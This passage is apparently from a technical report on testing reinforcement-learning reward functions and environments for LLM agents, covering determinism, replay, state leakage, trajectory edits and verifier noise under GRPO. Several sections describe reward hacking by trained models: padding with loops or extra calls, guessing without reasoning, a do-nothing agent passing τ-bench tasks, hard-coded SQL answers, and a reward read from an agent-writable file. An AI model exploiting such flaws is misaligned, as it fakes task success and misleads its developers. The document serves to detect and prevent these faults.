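Here |y| is the length of the response, l_max is the limit and l_cache is the width of the zone before it. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a zone of 2,000, a response of 9,000 tokens loses 0.05. A correct answer adds 0.9, so a model can never raise its reward by leaving the answer out to save length.

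Even a small length penalty can matter when every response in a group is wrong. If all of them earn the same 0.1 for correct formatting, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO would magnify it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The model would learn to write less on the problems it fails most often. *Magistral* scales the advantages over a larger batch instead of within each group, which should reduce the effect.

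Reward models can overcorrect too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of this in models trained to have no length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a comparison of two methods that weakened the correlation between length and reward. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where human annotators preferred the longer response. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to other biases, so a developer who adds a length penalty should rerun the tests for self-praise and formatting.

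Deletion tests edit stored responses, so they can miss the harm done when a length penalty applies to a model's reasoning. One of the 50 reward functions in Ahmadi and colleagues' search gave 5 points for a correct answer reached in at most 30 words of reasoning, and less for longer correct reasoning. Cutting the working out of a finished solution leaves the answer correct and the user no worse off, so the higher reward looks harmless. But the model needs the working to find the answer. After training with this reward, it wrote almost no reasoning and then guessed, and 1,270 of its 1,319 answers were wrong. Another function gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and −1 for anything else, and accuracy fell to 9.4%. To detect this kind of harm, the developer has to make the model solve the problems again with less room to reason and count how many it still gets right.

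## What does determinism mean when the environment has state?

The tests so far score a finished text. Once a model can change a database or a folder of files, the reward should also depend on the state of that database or folder. Suppose a customer-service agent ends two conversations with the same message, "I have cancelled your order." In the first, it called the cancellation tool and the database shows the cancellation. In the second, it never called the tool, so only the first conversation should be rewarded.

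The determinism rule therefore has to cover a whole episode. Keep x for the task and w for everything else that can vary between runs, and let z be the seed (the number from which a random generator produces its sequence) and a₁ to a_T the actions. The episode produces observations o, a final state s_T and a reward r:

$$F(x, z, a_{1:T}, w) = (o_{0:T},\; s_T,\; r)$$

The environment is deterministic if changing w changes none of the three. Here w also includes other episodes, whether earlier or concurrent.

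A developer can test this in four steps:

1. Reset the environment twice with the same seed and check that both episodes start the same way.
2. Record an episode, replay its actions in a new copy of the environment, and compare the observations, final state and reward.
3. Score the final state twice, and check that the rewards agree and that scoring left the state unchanged.
4. Run the episode after another one, then alongside another one, and check that nothing in it changes.

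### Which randomness to hold fixed

Randomness can enter an episode through the policy (the model's choice of actions), the transitions from one state to the next, the observations and the reward. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulated computer network with the first three of these. An attacking agent's policy chooses an action, and whether its exploit succeeds is a random transition. The three defending agents read security logs that the simulator mixes with random harmless traffic, so their observations are noisy. The reward adds no randomness of its own. For example, in one scenario a defender gets 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. Using an LLM judge to score the defenders instead would make the reward random as well.

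GRPO needs randomness in the policy to get different attempts at a task, but the tests replay recorded actions, which removes that randomness. Random transitions and observations can also be deliberate, as in NetForge RL, but they should be determined entirely by the seed so that a developer can reproduce them.

### What Gymnasium's checker covers

Gymnasium, a library that defines a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments, has a checker that runs the first test and a small part of the second. The checker resets the environment with seed 123, resets it again without a seed, and then repeats both resets. The first observation must match the third, and the second must match the fourth. The checker then takes one random action after a seeded reset, repeats the process, and compares the observation, the reward and whether the episode ended across the two runs. Arrays can differ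 by roughly one part in 100,000, but a reward that is an ordinary number must match exactly.

The developers reason in a code comment that one step should be enough for most environments. That may be true for a simple game, but many faults in files and databases appear only after several actions. The checker also skips the comparison if the author has flagged the environment as nondeterministic. It never replays a long episode, scores a finished one twice, checks files outside the environment, or runs two episodes at once.

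An older test for OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, goes further. The version in Qodo's *Validating Environment Behavior and Rendering in OpenAI Gym* creates two environments with the same seed, gives both the same 50 random actions and compares the environments at every step. Random actions rarely get far in an environment for language models, because most random commands would produce errors, so recorded episodes from a real model make better test inputs.

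### What a replay should compare

The result of a replay test depends on what the developer compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They ran the agent's recorded code from each run twice in fresh processes, first with the seed set once at the start and then with the random generator reset before every interaction. The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original.

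| What has to match | Seed set once | Generator reset before every interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run exceeded its time limit, so 70 is the highest possible count. With the seed set once, 29 runs failed the strictest comparison. In 25 of them, the printed expiry times of login tokens differed, and 24 of those still ended with the same database and verdict. The other four had the same output and verdict but different rows in the phone app's database.

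A developer who compares only verdicts will miss all of these differences. A live model reads the printed text and might act differently if it changes, and a later action may depend on the database. The environment's state can differ even when the verdict, printed text and database all match. In one run that passed every comparison, the random generator was in a different state, and the next password-reset request stored a different code. Liu and Lu studied one old version of AppWorld, so their counts don't show how common such differences are elsewhere.

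### Snapshots and random streams

Restoring a saved snapshot is often faster than replaying many actions, but it can lose the random number generator's position. A seeded generator works like a fixed list of numbers that the program reads from the top. If an episode has used 30 numbers and the snapshot doesn't record that, the restored copy starts again at the first number instead of the 31st.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured the effect in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times, using the original seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Restoring the random number generator's position removed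 every difference. A developer who compares only restored copies would miss this fault, so the test needs the original run as well. The final verdict never changed, but the experiment used a fixed policy that retried failed calls, and a model might respond to the failures differently.

Replaying actions after a crash can duplicate one, such as placing an order, because the developer may not know whether the last action took effect. To avoid this, *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, describes restoring the files, the running programs and the model's context from the same point. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes a training system that also compares fingerprints of the restored and expected states. If they don't match, the system quarantines the episode instead of scoring it.

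The environment also needs a random generator separate from the agent's. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) found that the agent and environment shared one generator in a simulator that assigns electric vehicles to charging stations. One agent drew up to 64 random numbers per learning step and another drew one, so the same seed produced different station failures for each. In all 42 pairs of runs with the same seed but different reward settings, vehicle demand matched but the pattern of station failures differed. A controlled rerun compared shared and separate generators in 28 matched pairs, and the sequence of failures differed in every pair. Separating the generators did not detectably change the result of the earlier comparison of reward settings, but seven seeds per setting may have been too few to detect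 a moderate effect.

In GRPO, a shared random-number generator would expose attempts in the same group to different random events, and training would credit the effects of those events to the agent's actions. To test for this, the developer runs two different agents with the same seed and compares the events that neither agent can influence.

This is one of eight checks in the charging checklist. Another tests for a fault that replay can't detect, because a replay would reproduce it exactly. A vehicle that could not get a station was counted as rejected again every simulated second, with a new penalty each time. In one set-up, the simulator recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 vehicles had set out. The check keeps one vehicle waiting for several steps and requires a single penalty. When Moumni and colleagues later used the checklist on the same project, it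 exposed two new faults but missed three, including worker processes that loaded the wrong configuration. They have not yet tried it on anyone else's code.

In NetForge RL, Jankowski combines several of these precautions. Each episode has its own generator, and log timestamps start from a seeded time instead of the real clock. The tests also compare a replay with a stored fingerprint of a known trajectory. This catches code changes that alter every run in the same way, which comparing two new runs would miss. A deliberate change will also break the match, so someone has to check the difference before storing a new fingerprint.

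### Scoring without changing the state

To grade an episode, a reward function often has to use the agent's database, and it can leave that database changed. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports this in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps customers played by a language model. The reward function records the agent's result, then resets the database and runs a reference solution to compute the expected result. It returns the right reward but never restores the database to the state the agent left it in.

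The benchmark's own program reads the reward once, so the fault does no harm there. Chen's program scored each episode separately after the session had ended, so it graded the reference solution. Of 4,320 episodes, 4,194 passed the database check, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

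To test for this, the developer takes a fingerprint of the final state, scores it, and repeats both steps. The test should include failed episodes, because after a success the agent's database already matches the reference solution's and the swap changes nothing. After a failure, the first score is 0 and the second is 1. Chen also checks that the order in which episodes are scored makes no difference, and that the reward function restores the state if it crashes halfway. To measure how well the full set of checks works, Chen put seven kinds of fault into reward functions. The checks detected faults of every kind, and 54 of the 57 variants, with no false alarms on the repaired version.

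A reward function can also rely on state that the agent can change. *Avalon-M1* (2026) mentions a test runner that read the reward from a file the agent could create.

### Leakage between episodes

An earlier episode can affect a later one if the reset is incomplete. Developers sometimes accept this. According to *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so its training environment returns to the home screen between episodes and does a full reset only occasionally. Files and clipboard contents can carry over. The designers consider this useful realism, but it means the same actions can earn different rewards.

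*Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) gives every trajectory its own workspace to keep parallel episodes separate. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) lets episodes share running applications, which saves start-up time, but keeps each episode's data separate.

The isolation test runs episode B alone, then after episode A, then with the actions of A and B interleaved. B's observations, final state and reward should be the same each time. NetForge RL's tests include the interleaved case. The test can reveal a leak only if A leaves some state behind.

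### Letting a tool choose the actions

Developers tend to test the sequences of actions they expect, but in stateful property-based testing, a tool generates the sequences. The developer defines the possible actions, the preconditions for each, and rules that must hold after every step. As Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* explains, the Python tool Hypothesis then combines the actions to look for a sequence that breaks a rule. When it finds one, it shrinks the sequence by removing or simplifying actions as long as the failure remains.

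Hypothesis' *Rule Based Stateful Testing* gives an example of a faulty priority queue, a data structure that should always return its smallest item first. The queue fails after five actions: add 1, add 0, add 0, remove an item, remove another. The second removal should return 0 but returns 1.

The same method can find a leak in a version of the leaflet task with files. The model saves each side effect to a folder, and when it finishes, the reward function gives 0.1 for each different correct side effect in the folder. Resetting the environment clears the conversation but, by mistake, not the folder. Hypothesis can start an episode, save a side effect or finish the episode, and a precondition stops it from starting a new episode until the current one has finished. After each episode, the test replays that episode alone in a new environment and compares the two rewards.

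Suppose the first failing sequence has 30 actions. Hypothesis can shrink it to five:

| Action | Folder afterwards | Reward | Reward in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start an episode | Empty | | |
| 2. Save "nausea" | Nausea | | |
| 3. Finish | Nausea | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4. Start an episode | Nausea | | |
| 5. Finish | Nausea | 0.1 | 0 |

The model does nothing in the second episode and gets 0.1. Gymnasium's checks would pass if the folder's contents don't appear in the first observations. Scoring the second episode twice would also miss the fault, because both scores are 0.1. A check that the folder is empty at the start would expose the fault one action sooner, but only a developer who had already thought of leftover files would write it.

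The leak also distorts training. Suppose four attempts run one after another in the same folder, and each saves one side effect that the others missed. Each should get a reward of 0.1, but they get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so it most strongly reinforces whichever attempt ran last.

Generated tests can be slow in a realistic environment. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps. If each step takes a second, a run can take up to 83 minutes before any shrinking. Shrinking also works poorly on intermittent faults, because it relies on the failure recurring in shorter sequences.

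### When exact replay is impossible

A live website can change between two runs. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that updates can change the right answer to a task, and that anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs interfere with automated runs.

One solution is to build imitation websites. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses ten of them, with content that depends only on a seed, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Another is to record web traffic and replay it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called Weblica that does this. However, altered trajectories may need pages that the recording lacks. Freezing the environment can also harm training. The survey cites a case in which models trained repeatedly against one frozen simulator earned rising rewards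 while their performance elsewhere fell. Developers may therefore want a frozen copy for testing and more variety for training.

If a language model simulates the customer, it may answer the same message differently each time, so in a replay the agent's recorded third message might answer a question that the customer never asked. The developer can test the database, the tools and the reward function exactly by recording the customer's replies along with the agent's actions and playing back both. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) recommends making, before grading begins, every model call that could affect the score, so that the grading is repeatable.

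To test the live system, the developer has to compare distributions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, where two runs must be identical, from equality in distribution, where many runs must produce the same outcomes in the same proportions. To test for equality in distribution, they recommend choosing a measure and an acceptable difference in advance. For example, the developer could run an agent many times in a new environment and many times in one that has just hosted another episode, then compare the success rates.

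If the true success rate is p in both conditions and each has n runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the developer wants to rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points between the two conditions. The observed difference, plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, has to stay between -10 and +10 points. Even if the two observed rates are identical, this takes 130 runs in each condition. Ruling out a difference of more than 5 points takes 520. The observed rates will usually differ a little by chance, so the developer should plan for more runs.

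An agent's behaviour can differ even when success rates are similar. When Chen changed the language of τ-bench's simulated customer, overall success did not detectably change, but the rate at which one agent's behaviour broke down during an episode changed by a factor of two to ten. The developer should therefore also compare measures such as the number of turns, the tools the agent calls and the share of episodes that end in a loop.

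## Which changes to a trajectory should not raise its reward?

A model that acts over many turns can pad its work with actions as well as words. It might look up the same order five times, or cancel a booking and then make it again. Once an environment passes the determinism tests, a developer can add such actions to a recorded episode, rerun it and check that the reward doesn't rise.

### Why the altered episode has to run again

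A developer can paste a paragraph into a text response and score the result, but this doesn't work for most trajectories because later observations depend on earlier actions.

Suppose an agent for an online shop looks up a customer's orders, cancels order 501, creates a return label and emails it to the customer. The label tool returned "L-1". To test for duplication, the developer copies the label step within the transcript, so both copies show the result "L-1". No real run could produce that transcript, because a second call would have returned "L-2" and left two labels in the shop's database.

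Running the new list of actions produces real observations, but the later actions may no longer fit them. If the developer inserts a label for someone else before this customer's, this customer's label becomes L-2, but the recorded email still sends L-1. Sending the wrong label lowers the reward, which could hide a gain from the extra action.

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that builds tool environments and trains agents in them, distinguishes between external and internal parameters. External parameters are values a user could supply, such as a city. Internal parameters, such as a hotel's ID number, come from the output of earlier calls. A replay program can store each internal parameter as a reference, such as "the label that step 3 returned", and fill in the value from the new run.

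Some actions can't be repaired like this. "Click the third result" means something different once the search results have changed. The developer should record such a case as invalid, not as a pass. Or the developer can let the model choose its own actions after the edit, but its choices are random, so the developer has to compare average rewards over many runs.

A fixed list can also succeed when it shouldn't. If the developer deletes the lookup of the customer's orders, the recorded cancellation still works because the list already contains the number 501, which a live agent would not have known without the lookup.

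If the shop's tools sometimes fail at random, an inserted call can also shift the random numbers and change which later calls fail. Giving each original action its own fixed seed prevents this.

Edits to text alone may not require a new run. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two trajectories. For some pairs, the researchers made the worse trajectory by editing only the assistant's visible text and leaving the recorded tool calls and outputs unchanged. The tools received the same input, so their outputs are still valid. If the edited text goes to a simulated customer, however, the customer might have replied differently, so the episode has to run again.

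### What each change should do to the reward

The table lists nine changes. Before trying any of them, the developer should replay the unedited actions and confirm that they reproduce the original reward.

| Change | Expected effect on the reward | Precondition | Where the expectation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a no-op | No rise | The task state stays the same and time doesn't matter | The agent has to wait for an upload to finish |
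| Repeat a read-only call | No rise | Nothing has changed since the first call | Another customer may have taken the last seat |
| Repeat a call with side effects | A fall, or no change if the second call has no further effect | The task needs the effect only once | The customer asked for two gift cards |
| Swap two independent actions | No change | Neither action affects the other's result | One action changes the card on file and the other refunds to it |
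| Do and undo | No rise | The undo restores everything that matters | Switching a router off and on is the repair |
| Add empty conversation turns | No rise | The customer's replies stay the same | The customer fills the silence with a detail the agent needs |
| Stop early | A fall | The remaining actions were needed | The agent had already finished |
| Do nothing at all | The lowest reward | The task requires an action or an answer | The right response is to leave everything alone |
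| Reach the goal by another valid route | No change | Both routes meet every requirement | The shop's rules require an identity check first |

The developer has to know which calls only read data, and some environments declare this. In τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the tool definitions separate read-only tools from tools that write data, which is one reason *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used that benchmark. A label can still be wrong, for example if a tool labelled read-only opens a message and also marks it as read. Comparing fingerprints of the state before and after each call would reveal that.

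When a test repeats a tool call that has side effects, it should check whether the reward changes as the second call warrants, not only that it doesn't rise. Setting a delivery address twice leaves the database as it was after the first call, so the reward should stay the same. Issuing a $20 refund twice costs the shop another $20, so the reward should fall. A test that only checks for a rise would pass a reward function that ignores the second refund.

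Requiring equal rewards after swapping two calls exposes reward functions that compare the agent's calls with a reference list in strict order. It can also expose a database comparison that is too exact. If the agent creates two support tickets in the opposite order, each ticket gets the other's number, and a comparison that includes the numbers rejects a correct result.

Empty turns, such as "Let me look into that", are the conversational form of text padding. They are hard to test with a live simulated customer, because an empty turn could make the customer end the conversation too soon and lower the reward for a reason unrelated to padding. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit that found some of τ-bench's simulated customers ended conversations too soon. Playing back recorded customer replies avoids this problem.

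The developer can test early stopping by scoring the episode after every action. If a ten-action episode gets the full reward after the third action, either the last seven actions were unnecessary or the reward function doesn't measure their effects.

### A loop that earns 1.0

Suppose the shop's reward function gives 1 for resolving the request and 0.1 each time the agent opens the customer's record. The bonus is meant to encourage the agent to look before it acts. An agent that opens and closes the record ten times gets 1.0 in bonuses, as much as for resolving the request. Adding one open-and-close pair to a trajectory exposes the fault, because the reward rises by 0.1.

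A test that inserts only one loop could miss a smaller bonus. If each loop adds 0.005 to the reward and the tolerance is 0.02, the reward function passes, even though a hundred loops would add 0.5. The developer should therefore insert as many loops as the turn limit allows.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

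Ng, Harada and Russell gave a general remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. Each move from s to a new state s′ then earns an extra reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

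With γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the extra reward for a move is the change in potential. Over a trajectory from s₀ to s_T, the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A loop ends in the state where it began, so the changes in potential add up to zero. If the potential is 0 when the customer's record is closed and 0.1 when it is open, opening the record adds 0.1 to the reward and closing it subtracts 0.1, so doing both ten times adds nothing.

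With discounting, the terms still cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the developer gives every final state a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the states and the action can change the best policy in some environment.

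The discount factor in the formula has to match the one used in training. Suppose the formula uses γ = 0.9, and the potentials are −1 for a closed record and −0.9 for an open one. Negative potentials are common because minus the distance to the goal is a natural choice. Opening the record earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.19, and closing it earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0. Finishing the episode from the closed state earns 1.

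If training also discounts by 0.9, an agent that loops once and then finishes earns 0.19 + 0.81 × 1 = 1, the same as without the loop. If training adds up the rewards without discounting, each loop earns an extra 0.19, and ten loops earn an extra 1.9. When the reward is a plain sum over the trajectory, the formula therefore needs γ = 1.

Potential-based shaping does little for GRPO when GRPO scores whole trajectories. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt at a task, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can help algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. If the developer doesn't set the final potential to zero, each attempt gets partial credit for the state it ends in. Loops still add no reward, but an attempt can gain reward by stopping in a high-potential state, so the early-stopping test becomes more important.

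### The agent that does nothing

The simplest baseline is an agent that sends empty responses and calls no tools. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran one on τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, and it succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise that the rules forbid it. The correct final database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes without reading the rules or answering the customer.

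Dropping such tasks would remove a useful test of whether the agent can refuse. It would be better to require evidence of a refusal, such as a message explaining that the ticket can't be changed. The developer can also pair each impossible task with a similar one in which the change is allowed, so an agent can't do well on both by staying silent.

τ-bench also checks some answers by searching for the expected text within the agent's response, and Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent can pass such checks by listing every possible answer.

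The problem has been at least partly fixed. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository for the paper, announces a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from reaching 38%. The project page for *τ-bench* directs users to τ²-bench, which includes its own code fixes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports other known problems, in grading or specification, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. None of these sources establishes what a do-nothing agent would score on τ²-bench or the 26 remaining tasks, so developers who use them should run the baseline again.

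For rewards that compare final states, Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every state that a successful agent could reach, checking parts of the state that the task should not change, and making the expected state hard to reach by trivial changes. The first would help with alternative routes, the second with unwanted side effects, and the third with agents that do nothing.

### Five published rewards

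Five recent reward designs for agents that use tools show how the list applies in practice.

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) aim to reward what a sequence of tool calls accomplishes, whatever path it takes. Their reward gives 1 point if the sequence is well formed, up to 3 if the calls match the tools' definitions, 1 if every call runs successfully and 5 if the final answer is correct. It then scales the total to between 0 and 1.

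*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a trajectory a reward of 1 if it passes two checks and 0 otherwise. The final state must match the state that the reference actions produce, and the trajectory must include every essential call in the reference with the right parameters.

The EnvFactory reward mixes three parts:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \beta P_{\text{length}}$$

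R_traj measures how well the calls match a reference sequence, R_state checks the final database and P_length penalises long sequences. The paper calls the weight γ, but this report uses β because γ is the discount factor here.

*PARL-MT* (Chai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scores each action separately and adds up the scores. An action gets α_fmt for the right format, α_schema for a valid call and α_acc for completing the task, minus λ if the action is non-empty.

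Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvLunch*, give the agent a database and the result of a hidden series of queries, and the agent has to write queries that produce the same result. The reward function runs both sets of queries on K altered copies of the database and takes the lowest agreement m, which lies between 0 and 1. It multiplies m by a bonus for using few turns:

$$R = \left(1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{\max}}\right)\right) \times \min_{1 \le k \le K} m_k$$

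Here t is the number of turns the agent took, and t_max is the limit, which is 16 for the database language SQL.

The verdicts in the next table are derived from these formulas, not measured by running the code. They use α = 0.5 for EnvFactory.

| Reward | Extra read-only call | Duplicate call that changes data | Another valid route | No action at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIER | No change | No change if the answer is still right | No change if every call runs | Possibly 0.5 |
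| RC-GRPO | No change, unless it supplies a missing essential call | 0 if the final state differs | 0 if it skips an essential call | 0 if the task has an essential call |
| EnvFactory | Falls, unless it matches a missing reference call | Loses credit for the final state | May lose credit for matching | 0.5 if the task changes no data |
| PARL-MT | Rises if a valid call earns more than it costs | The same, but may lose the payment for success | No change if it takes as many calls | 0 |
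| EnvLunch | Falls | Does not arise, since the tasks are queries | No change if it takes as many turns | 0 |

PARL-MT is the design most vulnerable to extra calls. Without discounting, each additional valid call changes the reward by α_fmt + α_schema − λ. If the two bonuses are 0.1 each and the penalty λ is 0.05 (invented values), an extra call raises the reward by 0.15. Training episodes allowed up to ten actions, so an agent that needs three calls could add seven more and gain 1.05. Raising λ to 0.25 removes that incentive, but each valid call then lowers the reward by 0.05, so an agent that expects to fail does best by making no calls. TIER avoids both problems by checking the whole sequence once, so a second valid call adds nothing to the reward.

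The available measurements show no sign that PARL-MT's model padded its work. On 50 τ-bench conversations, the trained model averaged 23.3 steps with 40% accuracy, compared with 27.1 steps and 26% for the baseline. But Chai and colleagues also trained the model to summarise its progress and plan ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

A reward based on a reference sequence can also rise when the agent adds a useless call. Suppose EnvFactory's match is the share of reference calls the agent made. An agent that reaches the right state with three of four reference calls gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.875. If the missing call is a lookup, adding it at the end, when it can no longer inform any decision, raises the reward to 1, less any length penalty. In RC-GRPO, the same addition could raise the reward from 0 to 1, because the check as stated requires essential calls to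 appear but does not specify their order.

Matching against the reference also causes false negatives. If the reference moves a file, an agent that copies the file and deletes the original reaches the same final state without making the essential call, and RC-GRPO gives it 0. Checking the state alone would accept both routes, but it would also reward doing nothing on a task that only asks for information. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off on a function-calling benchmark, where EnvFactory did worse with only the state check or only the reference match than with a mixture of the two. Equal weights gave the best peak accuracy, 41.38%. They kept the weight of the length penalty fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what the penalty contributes.

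Kulkarni and colleagues argue that reference-based rewards fail on longer tasks because they penalise valid alternatives. They compared TIER with ToolRL, a reward that matches reference trajectories. Accuracy was 93.3% with TIER and 24.4% with ToolRL on tasks that need four calls, and 90% and 0% on tasks that need five or six.

The gap is large, but another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation. They also trained with TIER's reward without the point for successful execution. That version uses no reference trajectory, so it doesn't penalise alternative routes, yet it scored 22.2% at four calls and 0% at five and six, almost the same as ToolRL. The gap may therefore be due more to the execution check than to the treatment of alternatives.

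TIER's partial credit needs a test with trajectories that do nothing useful. A valid but irrelevant call followed by a wrong answer earns 5 of the 10 points, or 0.5. An empty sequence could earn the same if the code treats "every call succeeded" as true when there are no calls. Kulkarni and colleagues report that giving the correct answer a lower weight led models to satisfy the formal checks without solving the task.

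EnvLunch's brevity bonus can reward stopping early. In SQL tasks, agreement can be partial because it measures how many rows two results share. An agent that stops after four turns with 85% agreement receives 1.375 × 0.85 = 1.17, while one that gets every row right in twelve turns receives 1.125. Applying the bonus only when agreement is exact would remove this incentive.

The altered databases can expose a fault that none of the nine changes would catch. An agent can print the expected result without querying the database, and rerunning its answer on the same data would always give the right output. Liu and colleagues therefore run the agent's queries on altered copies of the data. Each copy lacks 30% of the rows in every table with at least 20 rows. They keep only tasks whose result changes in at least one copy, so a fixed answer can't reach full agreement.

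This design also has the most direct measurement. When Liu and colleagues trained without the altered copies, the agent stopped querying the database and submitted only queries that contained hard-coded answers. Its accuracy on 208 held-out tasks was 16.8%, compared with 28.1% before training and 46.1% after training with the copies.

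## What happens in training when a reward fails one of these tests?

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question. All are equally wrong, but the reward function gives four of them 0.02 for padding. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.01, so GRPO gives each padded response an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1. The advantages would be the same if those four responses had been correct and earned a full point each.

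If a share q of the responses in a tied group are padded, and ε is small enough to ignore, the advantage of each padded response is

$$A_{\text{padded}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If only one of the eight is padded, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are padded, the rewards are tied again and every advantage is zero.

Padding matters much less when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose four of the eight responses are correct and earn 1 point, and two correct and two wrong responses earn the extra 0.02 for padding. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.5, so padding raises a response's advantage by only 0.04, compared with 2 in the tied group.

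The harm from a small bonus therefore depends on how often groups tie. If the model's attempts at a question are independent and each succeeds with probability s, all eight get the same result with probability s⁸ + (1 − s)⁸. This is 66% for a question the model solves 5% of the time, and less than 1% for one it solves half the time.

Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages would be only ±0.01. DAPO's filter for tied groups would keep this group if applied to the total reward, because the padding bonus breaks the tie. Applying the filter only to the correctness part of the reward would remove the group.

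A noisy judge breaks ties too, but noise doesn't consistently favor one kind of response. Suppose half the responses in each of 100 tied groups are padded. If padding earns a bonus, the padded responses have an average advantage of +1. If the rewards differ only through noise, the padded responses' average advantage will typically be about 0.04 above or below zero.

### Random errors and the factor J

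Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Most failures of the determinism test are probably close to this. One exception is a time limit on a busy machine, which gives the same program different rewards on different runs but always works against slow programs, so the model can learn to avoid the error.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect of random errors with a factor called Youden's J:

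$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. J is the difference between these averages, in this case 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, correct and wrong answers earn the same on average, and when it is negative, wrong answers earn more.

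GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this. The formulas in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) imply that, in a large group, the average advantage of a correct response is

$$\frac{J\,b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where b is the share of responses that are wrong and q is now the share that the verifier rewards. With half the responses wrong, the verifier in the example gives correct responses an average advantage of 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. With 95% wrong, the figures are 1.57 and 4.36. The same error rates remove 30% of the signal on the medium question and 64% on the hard one, because false rewards for the many wrong answers widen the spread.

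Swapping the two error rates leaves J at 0.7 but raises the advantage on the hard question to 1.95, so false positives do more damage there than false negatives. This may help explain a result Gupta and Joshi report from the *Rate or Fate?* code-generation experiments. With J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. In the same experiments, models learned more slowly when J was positive, learned nothing when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative.

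Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But J doesn't predict every case. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

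### Why flipping single rewards does more harm

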